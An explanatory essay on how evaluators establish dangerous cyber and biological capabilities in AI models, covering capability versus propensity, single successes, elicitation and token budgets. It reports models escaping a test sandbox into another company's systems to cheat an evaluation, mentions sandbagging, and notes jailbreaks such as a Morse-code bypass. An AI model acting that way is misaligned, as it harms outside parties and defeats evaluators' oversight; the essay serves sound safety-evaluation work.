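# Establishing dangerous capabilities in AI models before their outputs show a stable pattern

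## What a dangerous-capability claim says and how tests bear on it

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI models for skills that could help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing biological weapons. A capability counts as dangerous if it would make a specified serious harm materially easier, faster or cheaper for someone, or for the model itself, to cause. Developers do much of the testing, alongside government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent organisations such as the research non-profits METR and RAND. These testers cannot wait for full evidence, because models improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". It notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing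 could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Evaluation results are often mixed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an Anthropic model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. A government deciding what to advise businesses needs a better description of what the model can do than "it can take over a network", which fits the three successes, or "it usually fails", which fits all ten attempts.

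Mixed results are normal for language models, the kind of AI at issue here. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same model with the same instructions can therefore write something different each time. The difference may be trivial on a short question, but in an attack of several dozen steps, an early choice, such as which machine to probe first, changes what the model encounters afterwards.

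A task is a piece of work whose outcome evaluators can check. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, and it lasts until the model succeeds or reaches a set limit. The most common task in cyber testing is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security exercise that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network in which a model can safely try a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones", used in the example above, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours.

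A model on its own only produces text, so evaluators run it inside a scaffold, which is software that turns the text into commands, executes them and feeds back the results, often with tools and memory added. They also set a token budget, the most text that the model may process in one run. The budget affects results considerably. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on its ranges, and performance was still rising at that limit. Developers use test results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which their safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

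### Capability, propensity and uplift

Someone who calls a model dangerous at hacking may mean that it can hack, that it tends to, or that it makes its users better at hacking. A model can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

A model's capabilities are the things it can do, but definitions differ on how reliably it must succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give a rough definition: a model can do something if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. A model that succeeds three times in ten would hardly meet the first definition, but it would meet the second, provided that the claim states the success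 rate and the conditions. A good part of the argument over thin evidence depends on whether a model must usually succeed at a task to count as capable of it.

A model's propensity is what it tends to do. A model may be able to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refuse to do so. An evaluator who scores the refusal as a failure mistakes the model's propensity for its capability.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the contrast into mathematics. They borrow from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models the chance that a given test-taker gets a given question right. For a capability the chance of success is

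P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a (a positive number) how sharply success rises as ability overtakes difficulty. More ability never hurts. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and a model that falls somewhat short still succeeds now and then: with a = 1, a rate of three in ten puts its ability about 0.85 below the difficulty. Nowhere on this curve does "cannot" turn into "can". Anyone who wants such a point has to choose it.

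A propensity behaves differently, because too much of it can hurt as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, so that success is likely only between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where A scales the peak to 1. Their example for risk aversion is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble has the highest expected value, and a model can miss it by being too timid or too reckless. In their experiments, propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did separately.

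Capability and propensity both matter for risk, too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for evaluators to assess capabilities to find hazards, and propensities to judge how likely the capabilities are to cause harm. The EU's code of practice also has developers examine both, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Propensity matters most when no human attacker is involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal cyber evaluation, its models had broken out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models used what they found there to cheat on the evaluation, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The evaluators had meant to test the models' cyber skills but had not intended the models to use them against an outside company.

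How much a model helps a person is its uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and they measure it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people without it).

A U of 1 means no help, and a U of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If a novice could do nothing unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which they treat as a warning flag rather than a quantity. Their design needs at least three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model by itself, and people with the model. Without the model-alone group, nobody could tell whether the people using the model contributed anything or only passed on its output. The word "uplift" can mislead because productivity researchers also use it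 for gains at harmless work, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out.

A model's capability and the uplift it gives users can differ even on the same tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of testing at RAND. In the first, people had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. The uplift was statistically insignificant, and users almost never solved the harder challenges. The team later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a scaffold that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Running newer models, it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in all. Because both the model and the scaffold changed between rounds, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The second round also measured what the software did under light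 supervision by researchers and did not test novices using it. It is therefore an inference, though a small one, that novices who can install Claude Code now have these skills within reach.

### "It can" and "it cannot"

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of that run, and later failures don't change that. Evaluators still have to check that the success was genuine, and a single success doesn't establish how often the model would succeed. The claim that a model cannot do a task is much broader, because it covers every prompt, scaffold and budget that a relevant attacker might use, including those nobody has thought of yet. Ten failures in one set-up are evidence only about that set-up. For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds on capability and leaving a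 safety margin above them. Similarly, when Mythos Preview failed on a second range, built around industrial equipment, AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking the equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, as used in the nuclear and aviation industries. The one in the paper argues that a model lacks the skill to raise cyber risk even with no safeguards in place. The developer must rule out two explanations for a low score besides inability. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough to draw out the skill, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and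 colleagues want evaluators to address the first problem through repeated rounds of better prompts, tools and further training until the gains tail off. How far to go depends on the attacker, since a state can get more out of a model than an amateur can.

Failing a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the failure reflects real inability, and a handful of failed runs is poor evidence of that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument by Righetti that a model which fails such a test is likely to be safe in that respect, whereas a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. This would make failure the stronger evidence. Righetti is reasoning from the test to the harm, and passing the test is usually much easier than causing the harm. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to be able to guide a non-expert to a bioweapon, and many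 models that can answer them could not do so either.

The same review contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers must prove a model dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. Who bears the burden of proof determines whether tests must show that a model can do something dangerous or that it cannot. When the evidence is thin, the party with that burden loses. One reason to lean towards caution, given by Vaccaro and colleagues, is that overlooking a model that enables an attacker to cross a catastrophic threshold does more harm than a false alarm.

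### Ways for evidence to be thin

Evidence can be thin in several ways at once, and the remedy for one often doesn't help with another. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that its suite of short cyber exercises contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Any statement about long tasks therefore depends heavily on those six. Running each of them a hundred times would measure their success rates precisely but wouldn't show how a model would perform on a different long task.

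AISI also used one simple scaffold and capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over the years. It acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. The comparison with humans is also incomplete, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. A result can also go out of date without any change in the product's name. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview solved the industrial range that the earlier one had failed.

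Another problem is the small number of runs. AISI's capture-the-flag scores for recent models are averages over five runs, and its range results at the largest budgets are based on ten or fewer. Long runs are expensive, and the hardest tasks, which matter most to the claim, tend to get the fewest runs.

### From a threat scenario to a claim

The template by Goemans and colleagues lays out a single test from beginning to end, starting with a threat scenario that names an actor, a method and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The scenario includes the actor because the danger depends on what the actor lacks. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts a skill as a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm;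 an explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges. Developers then infer cyber risk as a whole from a few scenarios. They choose the easiest harmful ones, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that their list is fairly complete. It doesn't cover wholly new kinds of attack, which Goemans and colleagues leave to monitoring after release.

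Testing a model on a real power grid would be irresponsible, so the evaluator uses a proxy task that is safe to run and should track the real skill. Here the proxies are two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Proxies in biology have to be cruder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen, since nobody can test whether the amateur could build the weapon. The evaluator infers real-world performance from performance on the proxy, and needs expert judgement or trials with people to support that inference. Commercial pressure can bias the choice of proxy, because a developer eager to release a model has a reason to pick tasks that the model does badly.

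The evaluator next needs a pass mark, which should come from observing how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only a web search. The evaluator then runs the model on the tasks and scores the results. Going from score to ability is also an inference, even though a percentage looks like a measurement. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. For example, if a model succeeds in three of ten runs, an evaluator who averages the runs reports a score of 30%, while one who takes the best attempt reports a pass.

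If the score stays below the mark in every set-up that the scenario calls for, the developer concludes that the model cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level. A score above the mark defeats that argument but does not prove that the model can. Few proxy tasks can support both conclusions, because failure supports "cannot" only if the task is no harder than the real attack, and success supports "can" only if it is no easier.

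Each step may also be sound while the argument as a whole is not. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) traces this problem to the links between inferences, since each inference has to end exactly where the next begins. Suppose the score comes from a model working alone in a scaffold, the pass mark from people working alone, and the scenario from a person chatting with the model. Even if all three rest on careful work, they support no claim about that person until someone connects them.

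AISI limited its claim about Mythos Preview to what its evidence supported. It concluded from the completed range that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access to them. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said it could not be sure how the model would fare against a well-defended system.

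## Whether a capability must show a regular pattern

Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in three runs out of ten. Whether that makes it capable of taking over such a network depends on what "capable" means. Several groups of machine-learning researchers treat a capability as a regular pattern in a model's results, so for them a few successes at most suggest a capability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. On a third view, a model can do whatever it has done, so one success is enough to establish a capability.

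### Capability as a regular pattern

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) treats capability as a regular pattern, but for a purpose that has little to do with danger. It aims to identify which training data to change when a model does badly on a test. A single wrong answer is of little use for that, because the model may have erred by chance, the question may be ambiguous, or the scoring software may have misread the answer. The paper therefore groups questions that share four features: the information the model has to work from, the type of task, the operations that solve it, and the form the answer must take. It calls each group a capability slice and defines capability as the model's "stable performance pattern" across slices.

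One of their cases shows why the grouping is useful. Extra training had cut a model's score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, by nearly half, to 25.14. The form of the answers showed that the model often gave the right one but then kept writing, because the training process had ignored the marker that ends a text. After they corrected this, the score rose to 66.44, higher than the original model's, so the drop had not come from a loss of reasoning ability.

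The reasons for distrusting a single failure apply less strongly to a single success. An ambiguous question or a misread answer can easily cause a right answer to be marked wrong, but it seldom causes a hacking test to record a captured flag when the break-in failed.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) want to copy a capability from one model into another without training. They run two versions of a source model, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and record the difference in their activations, the numbers that a model computes on its way to each token. They then translate this difference into the internal format of a target model and add it while the target runs. On their definition, a model M has a capability if its average score over questions q and prompts p,

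E[m(M; q, p)],

is significantly above a baseline and survives minor changes of wording, where m is the score on one question with one prompt. An average suits them because they compare whole versions of a model, not single answers. With the transferred difference, a small model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark went from 8.0% to 20.1%.

They call a capability latent if prompting or steering of this kind can bring it out, and absent only if the model would need training to acquire it. By this definition, a model with a low average may still have a capability that the right prompt would reveal. They also use "capability" and "behaviour" interchangeably, which in danger testing would mean mistaking a model's refusal to do something for an inability to do it.

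Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* whether reinforcement learning, here training that rewards a model for answers that software can check, creates new capabilities or only brings out old ones. They judge capability separately for each problem, using the probability P that a single attempt succeeds. They count a model as having the capability if P is at least 0.125 and as lacking it if P is below about 0.023, and they call anything between "transitional". The upper threshold is 1/8 because at that rate eight attempts produce one correct answer on average. They chose the lower threshold because a model that fails 128 times in a row may still have a true success rate of up to about 3/128, at 95% confidence.

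Wang and colleagues' main example is a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.3 solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, and counts as incapable. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability of solving the problem rises to about 0.168, and the model counts as capable. Wang and colleagues conclude that training has created a new capability. Someone who counted each step as a separate capability would say that training had improved five existing ones.

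The same arithmetic applies to long attacks. If the 32 steps of AISI's range were independent and a model had one chance at each, it would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish three runs in ten. At 90% per step, it would finish only about 3% of runs. Real runs are easier because a model can often retry a failed step, but a model with a low completion rate may still be quite skilled at the individual steps.

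Wang and colleagues intend the upper bound to keep out "lucky guesses". This works in their tests, where the model has to produce an exact algebraic result, but not in general, because a success can be rare without being lucky. Blind guessing gets a four-option question right 25% of the time, which is twice the bound. A model that writes a working exploit in one run out of twenty falls below the bound, even though nobody writes a working exploit by guessing. By the same reasoning that set the bound, a user who could make a thousand attempts would set it at 0.001, so it depends as much on how many attempts the user will make as on the model.

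### Capability as what a model manages when it tries

Harding and Sharadin build their account around the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He correctly calls one vase a forgery, but a coin toss could have given the same answer. Their first requirement is therefore reliability. The more reliably someone succeeds, the stronger the evidence that they have the ability.

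Harding and Sharadin imagine a language model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token equally likely. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything that another language model might write. If a chance of success were enough for a capability, UNIFORM could do everything, but they think it has hardly any abilities.

The UNIFORM example works against the claim that a model can do whatever it has some chance of doing. It is much weaker against an argument based on an actual success on a hard task. How much one success proves depends on how easily something without the skill could have produced it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance that UNIFORM writes one particular 20-token command is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so an evaluator who finds such a command in the logs, and sees that it worked, can disregard the UNIFORM example. One success in the case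 of Kevin's vase proves much less, because a guesser gets it right half the time.

Their second requirement is that an account separate competence from performance. Kevin doesn't lose his eye for porcelain when he is distracted or the light is poor. Language models are at least as sensitive to their surroundings. Changing the prompt can turn failure into success, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse) can turn a refusal into a full answer. In such cases, the method of drawing out the capability has changed, but the model hasn't. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that scores possible next tokens, and they count prompts, sampling methods and scaffolds as background conditions. However, they would rather treat a very complex scaffold as creating a new model.

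These two requirements suggest a simple definition: a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and believe that most practitioners work with it. It fails to meet their third requirement, non-coincidence. Kevin might sort a hundred vases correctly because he has memorised them, or because he is sorting them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. A chatbot told to answer "57" to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but we wouldn't say it was adding. They also give a real example, BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. It owed much of its score to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote questions on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, its performance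 fell.

They therefore add a condition. A model can do X if, in some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across a range of tasks whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model is aiming at X. They call this aiming "trying", without supposing that the model has a will. They test for trying by changing the input in some ways that should affect the answer and others that shouldn't.

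An evaluator should measure a model's success rate only over the runs in which it attempts the task. Suppose that a model refuses in 60 of 100 runs and succeeds in 30 of the other 40. Its raw success rate is 30%, but the rate that bears on capability is 75%, since a refusal is not an attempt. Harding and Sharadin say that training on human feedback, which developers use to make models harmless, mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, not how well it does them when it tries. They point out that a little further training easily undoes this change. Counting only attempts suits danger testing far better than averaging over everything the model writes, although they warn that a rate based on only a few attempts is less reliable.

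Their account has trouble with a model trained so well that no prompt could ever make it try to produce, for example, hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability to produce it, yet it might still be true that the model would produce some if it tried. This case is hypothetical for now. The next part discusses the repair they suggest, which comes from the philosophy of ability.

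A more practical difficulty is that Harding and Sharadin put no number on "reliably". In a footnote, they allow that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if there is any situation in which the model does it. Strictly, this is a point about the range of situations rather than the success rate within them, since a model could produce hate speech every time in one odd situation and never elsewhere. But where a single success is enough to cause the harm, the same reasoning covers a model that succeeds only occasionally. A threshold that low leaves little of the reliability requirement. The requirement that success not be a coincidence still applies, because a success that came from a leaked answer or a broken test is not evidence of what the model would do to a real target.

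### One success and the older dispute about "can"

Long before language models, philosophers argued about whether a lucky success shows an ability. Boylan, in *Abilities and Success*, gives the name Success to the principle that if someone does X, then they can do X. He grants that it is compelling after the event, because once someone has sunk a putt or surfed a wave, we have to concede that they were able to. J. L. Austin also held, in his lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956), that in ordinary English doing a thing implies having the ability to do it. Anthony Kenny disagreed in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), arguing that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it.

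Mandelkern traces the dispute to two conflicting intuitions: that people can do only what is in some real sense under their control, and that doing something entails being able to do it. He accepts the second, based on how people judge the probability that somebody is able to do something. Others keep both intuitions by assigning each to a different sense of "able". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die. They had the simple ability to roll it, since they did, but not the intentional ability, which requires control. Control may also come in degrees, in which case the difference between the two abilities would be one of degree.

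Boylan (2021), in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, instead distinguishes what we can say about an ability before an attempt from what we can say after it. He thinks that the principle that success entails ability has counterexamples, and that it appeals to people because they confuse it with two inferences that do hold. If someone did X, they were able to do X, and if someone can't do X, they won't. In his example, a stranger runs into the sea with a surfboard as a huge wave rises, and may be a world-class surfer or a fool. If the stranger rides the wave in, nobody can then deny that they were able to. Saying beforehand that they can surf it is a stronger claim, because the outcome is still open. On this account, AISI may say that Mythos Preview was able to take over the network in three of its runs, but saying before an eleventh run that it can take over the network is a stronger claim.

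The phrase "was able to" can be ambiguous in a test report. In *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, Boylan and Schultheis discuss the sentence "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night", which on one prominent reading entails that Luc lifted it. Read the same way, "the model was able to escape its test environment" means that the model escaped on one occasion, not that it has a lasting ability to escape. An evaluator who means that the model has the lasting ability should state this explicitly and give the success rate.

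The demand for control makes sense for the questions that philosophers usually ask about ability, such as whether someone acted freely. It makes less sense for danger. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, works with about the strictest form of control there is, in which an agent is able to bring something about only if one of its actions guarantees it, whatever everyone else does. Write a for an attacker's possible actions and d for a defender's. Three statements are then easy to mix up:

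The attacker can ensure a breach: for some a, every d ends in a breach.

The attacker cannot ensure a breach: for every a, some d prevents it.

The defender can ensure safety: for some d, every a fails.

An attacker's inability to guarantee a breach does not make the defender safe, because each attack may need a different defence and the defender may not know which attack is coming. Wang also notes that an event can happen even if the agent could not guarantee it. A model that cannot guarantee a breach may therefore still cause one, which would harm the company whether or not the model was in control.

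Harding and Sharadin took their idea from an older theory, the conditional analysis, on which someone can do X if they would do X if they tried. Austin's best-known objection describes a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He tried and failed, so the conditional was false on that occasion, yet he had the ability. Requiring reliable success over many occasions answers this objection, but it doesn't help with people who are unable to try, which is the problem with the perfectly trained model.

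Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, answer that the thing tried need not be X itself. John can swim across the river if some action is practically available to him such that he swims across if he tries it. Harding and Sharadin have this revision in mind, and they suggest that for a model that only writes text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to write something that carries it out. This handles the perfectly trained model but brings probability back into the definition. It also fits a familiar kind of misuse, in which a model may refuse to attack a company but still write the separate parts of an attack for someone who asks for each as a routine tool.

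People can agree about the result of every run and still disagree about whether a model "can" do something, because they hold different facts fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has the specific ability to serve when on a court with a racquet and ball, but only the general ability when miles from any court. Harding and Sharadin apply the same distinction to a model behind a perfect content filter, software that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability, but the product that customers use lacks the specific one. David Lewis argued in "The Paradoxes of Time Travel" (1976) that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts. He could speak Finnish, given the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but not given that he had never learned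 it. Similarly, someone who holds the filter fixed will say that the model cannot help with an attack, while someone worried about thieves copying the model without the filter will say that it can. A claim that a model is dangerous should therefore state which facts it holds fixed, including whether the filter is in place.

### Which regularities a danger claim needs

"Stable pattern" can mean regular results across repeated runs of one task, similar tasks, different wordings of the instructions or different set-ups. A model can be regular in some of these ways and erratic in others. In an invented example, a test has five tasks, each a small website with the same type of security flaw. The evaluators use two wordings of the instructions and two scaffolds, one plain and one with memory and better tools. They make ten runs of every combination of task, wording and scaffold, 200 in all. Model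 A solves the first website in every run with the better scaffold, with either wording, and solves nothing else. Model B succeeds in exactly one of the ten runs for every combination.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one task | Always the same result | One success in ten |
| Similar tasks | One website of five | All five alike |
| Wordings | No difference | No difference |
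| Set-ups | Better scaffold only | No difference |
| Average over 200 runs | 10% | 10% |

If these rates are the true ones, the definitions lead to different conclusions. The average used by Balasubramanian and colleagues is the same for both models. By Wang and colleagues' bound, Model A is capable of one task and Model B of none, since Model B's success rate of 0.1 is less than 0.125. By Li and colleagues' definition, Model B has the more stable pattern, though it mostly fails. Harding and Sharadin would ask whether Model A had memorised the first website, and whether the harm was bad enough for one success in ten to count as reliable. If the successes are genuine, anyone who accepts existence proofs will say that both models can break into at least some websites of this kind.

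Which model is the more dangerous depends on the attacker. Attackers choose their own wording and, within their means, their own set-up, so it is no comfort that a model fails with most of them. They have less choice about their targets, and none about chance. A measure of danger should therefore take the best case over wordings and set-ups and then count tasks:

D(r) is the largest share of tasks, across all wordings and set-ups available to the attacker, on which the model's success rate is at least r.

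For Model A, D is 1/5 whatever r is. For Model B, D is 1 if r is 0.1 or less, and 0 if r is any higher. The choice of r decides which model looks worse, and it should depend on the consequences of a failed attempt. If failures go unnoticed, an attacker can try each website ten times with Model B and get into each with a probability of about 65%, or roughly three of the five. If the first failure alerts the owner, who then blocks further attempts, Model B has only a 10% chance of getting into each website, and the owner of a website like the first should worry more about Model A.

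Consistent success across runs matters, then, when a failed attempt has serious consequences or takes a lot of work to identify. A failure can expose an intruder who has to stay hidden. It can also stop a model that is acting against its operators' wishes, if they would shut it down after one failed attempt. In biology, a novice with ten different sets of instructions, one of them correct, may have to try each in a laboratory to find out which it is. Success in a network attack is often obvious, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't.

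How regularly a model succeeds across tasks determines how broad a claim its results can support. Model A's results support a claim about the first website but very little about websites in general. That narrow claim may be enough if the first website runs on software that thousands of companies use. AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview generalizes from the one range the model completed to small, weakly defended company networks. The three successes don't show how the model's results vary between such networks, so this generalization depends on how closely the range resembles them.

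Whether a model succeeds across different wordings and set-ups matters mainly as evidence of whether it has the capability. If Model A had stopped succeeding when the evaluators paraphrased the instructions, they would have had reason to suspect a memorised solution. Once they have ruled that out, one working wording is enough for an attacker who can find it and build the set-up. When evaluators test many combinations of wording and set-up only a few times each, the highest score will be partly due to luck, so they should run that combination again before they believe its score.

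The much broader claim that a model cannot break into these websites does need a stable pattern, and even a very regular run of failures may not be enough to establish it. An evaluator who had only the plain scaffold would have seen Model A fail in all 100 attempts.

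## Getting the model's best performance before judging it

Real models, too, can fail in one set-up and succeed in another. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the task "The Last Ones" until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, even from models that could do the task. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, larger budgets or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between that best performance and what the evaluator measured.

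A first score is usually a lower bound on a model's capability because most testing problems lower the score. The model may misread the instructions, lack a tool, run out of tokens or refuse. Leaked answers or a few lucky runs can raise the score, so evaluators have to rule these out before they rely on the bound. They can't measure the full gap between the score and the model's true best, because nobody knows that best, but each improvement shows that the gap was at least that large. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only about a test configuration unless it states how the evaluators elicited those capabilities.

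### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. An evaluator can ask the model to plan first, or show it worked examples. Details that seem irrelevant can matter. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after its release.

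An evaluator can always try another prompt. They can reasonably stop when several quite different kinds of prompt have failed to raise the score, but this may only mean that they have run out of ideas. AISI has its researchers first set a baseline and run a pilot study, and report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it.

Tools can matter more than wording, but how much a tool helps depends on the task. In 2025, before releasing the weights of its model gpt-oss (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that web browsing was one of the two main reasons for the model's gains in biology. In hacking exercises, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress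 only 4% of the time. Browsing also creates work for the evaluator, because the solutions to many public exercises are online. The researchers had to find and block the sites that carried them.

A scaffold also has to keep a long run going after the text exceeds what the model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise the earlier part of a run whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, then replaced that part with the summary. Building such software takes skilled labour, and a success may be partly due to a good scaffold.

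Logs of failed runs are the best guide to whether a scaffold needs more work. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss misjudged the time limits on its tools, made errors in calling them and abandoned promising approaches too soon. A better scaffold might prevent some of these failures, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simple. If a model's tools all work and it still overlooks the weakness in the target, further engineering is less likely to help.

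### Token budget and number of tries

AISI compares models by their time horizon, the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. For its short cyber exercises, AISI uses a probability of 80% and stops each run at 2.5 million tokens. It estimates that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest exercise in the suite takes an expert 12 hours.

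The low token limit keeps models comparable over time and makes time horizons measurable. AISI explains that without it, the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises every time. These are good reasons to use the limit to compare models, but not to judge how dangerous a model is. The limit can also make progress look slower. Among models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

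A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, since the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that for about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, but a full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each.

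Evaluators can use one set of long runs to plot success against budget, without rerunning the test at each budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends checking which completed runs would have succeeded under lower limits.

The curve helps to decide when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2),

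where y is the score at a given budget. They treat the curve as flat if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this standard, all ten models in their data on AISI's short exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

The results on "The Last Ones" are less uniform. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens when AISI tested it. McFadyen and colleagues later analysed five models on the range, including the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the newer checkpoint had levelled off at a high score. With 32 steps and five runs, one extra step in one run would have raised the average by about 0.6 points, so a flat average between 50 and 100 million tokens means that no run completed another step. Any run that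 had already taken over the network had no steps left to complete. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, also levelled off, but at a low score, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability.

Other evidence suggests that extra tokens sometimes add very little. In the cyber tests in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models achieved most of their successes with less than 2.5 million tokens, and raising the budget to 5 million made almost no difference. However, those tests stopped well short of the 10 to 50 million tokens at which AISI saw late successes. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance plateaus for models from every release period, but at larger budgets for newer models. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a budget that was enough for last year's models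 is enough for this year's.

How much extra tokens help also depends on the subject. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the performance of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit.

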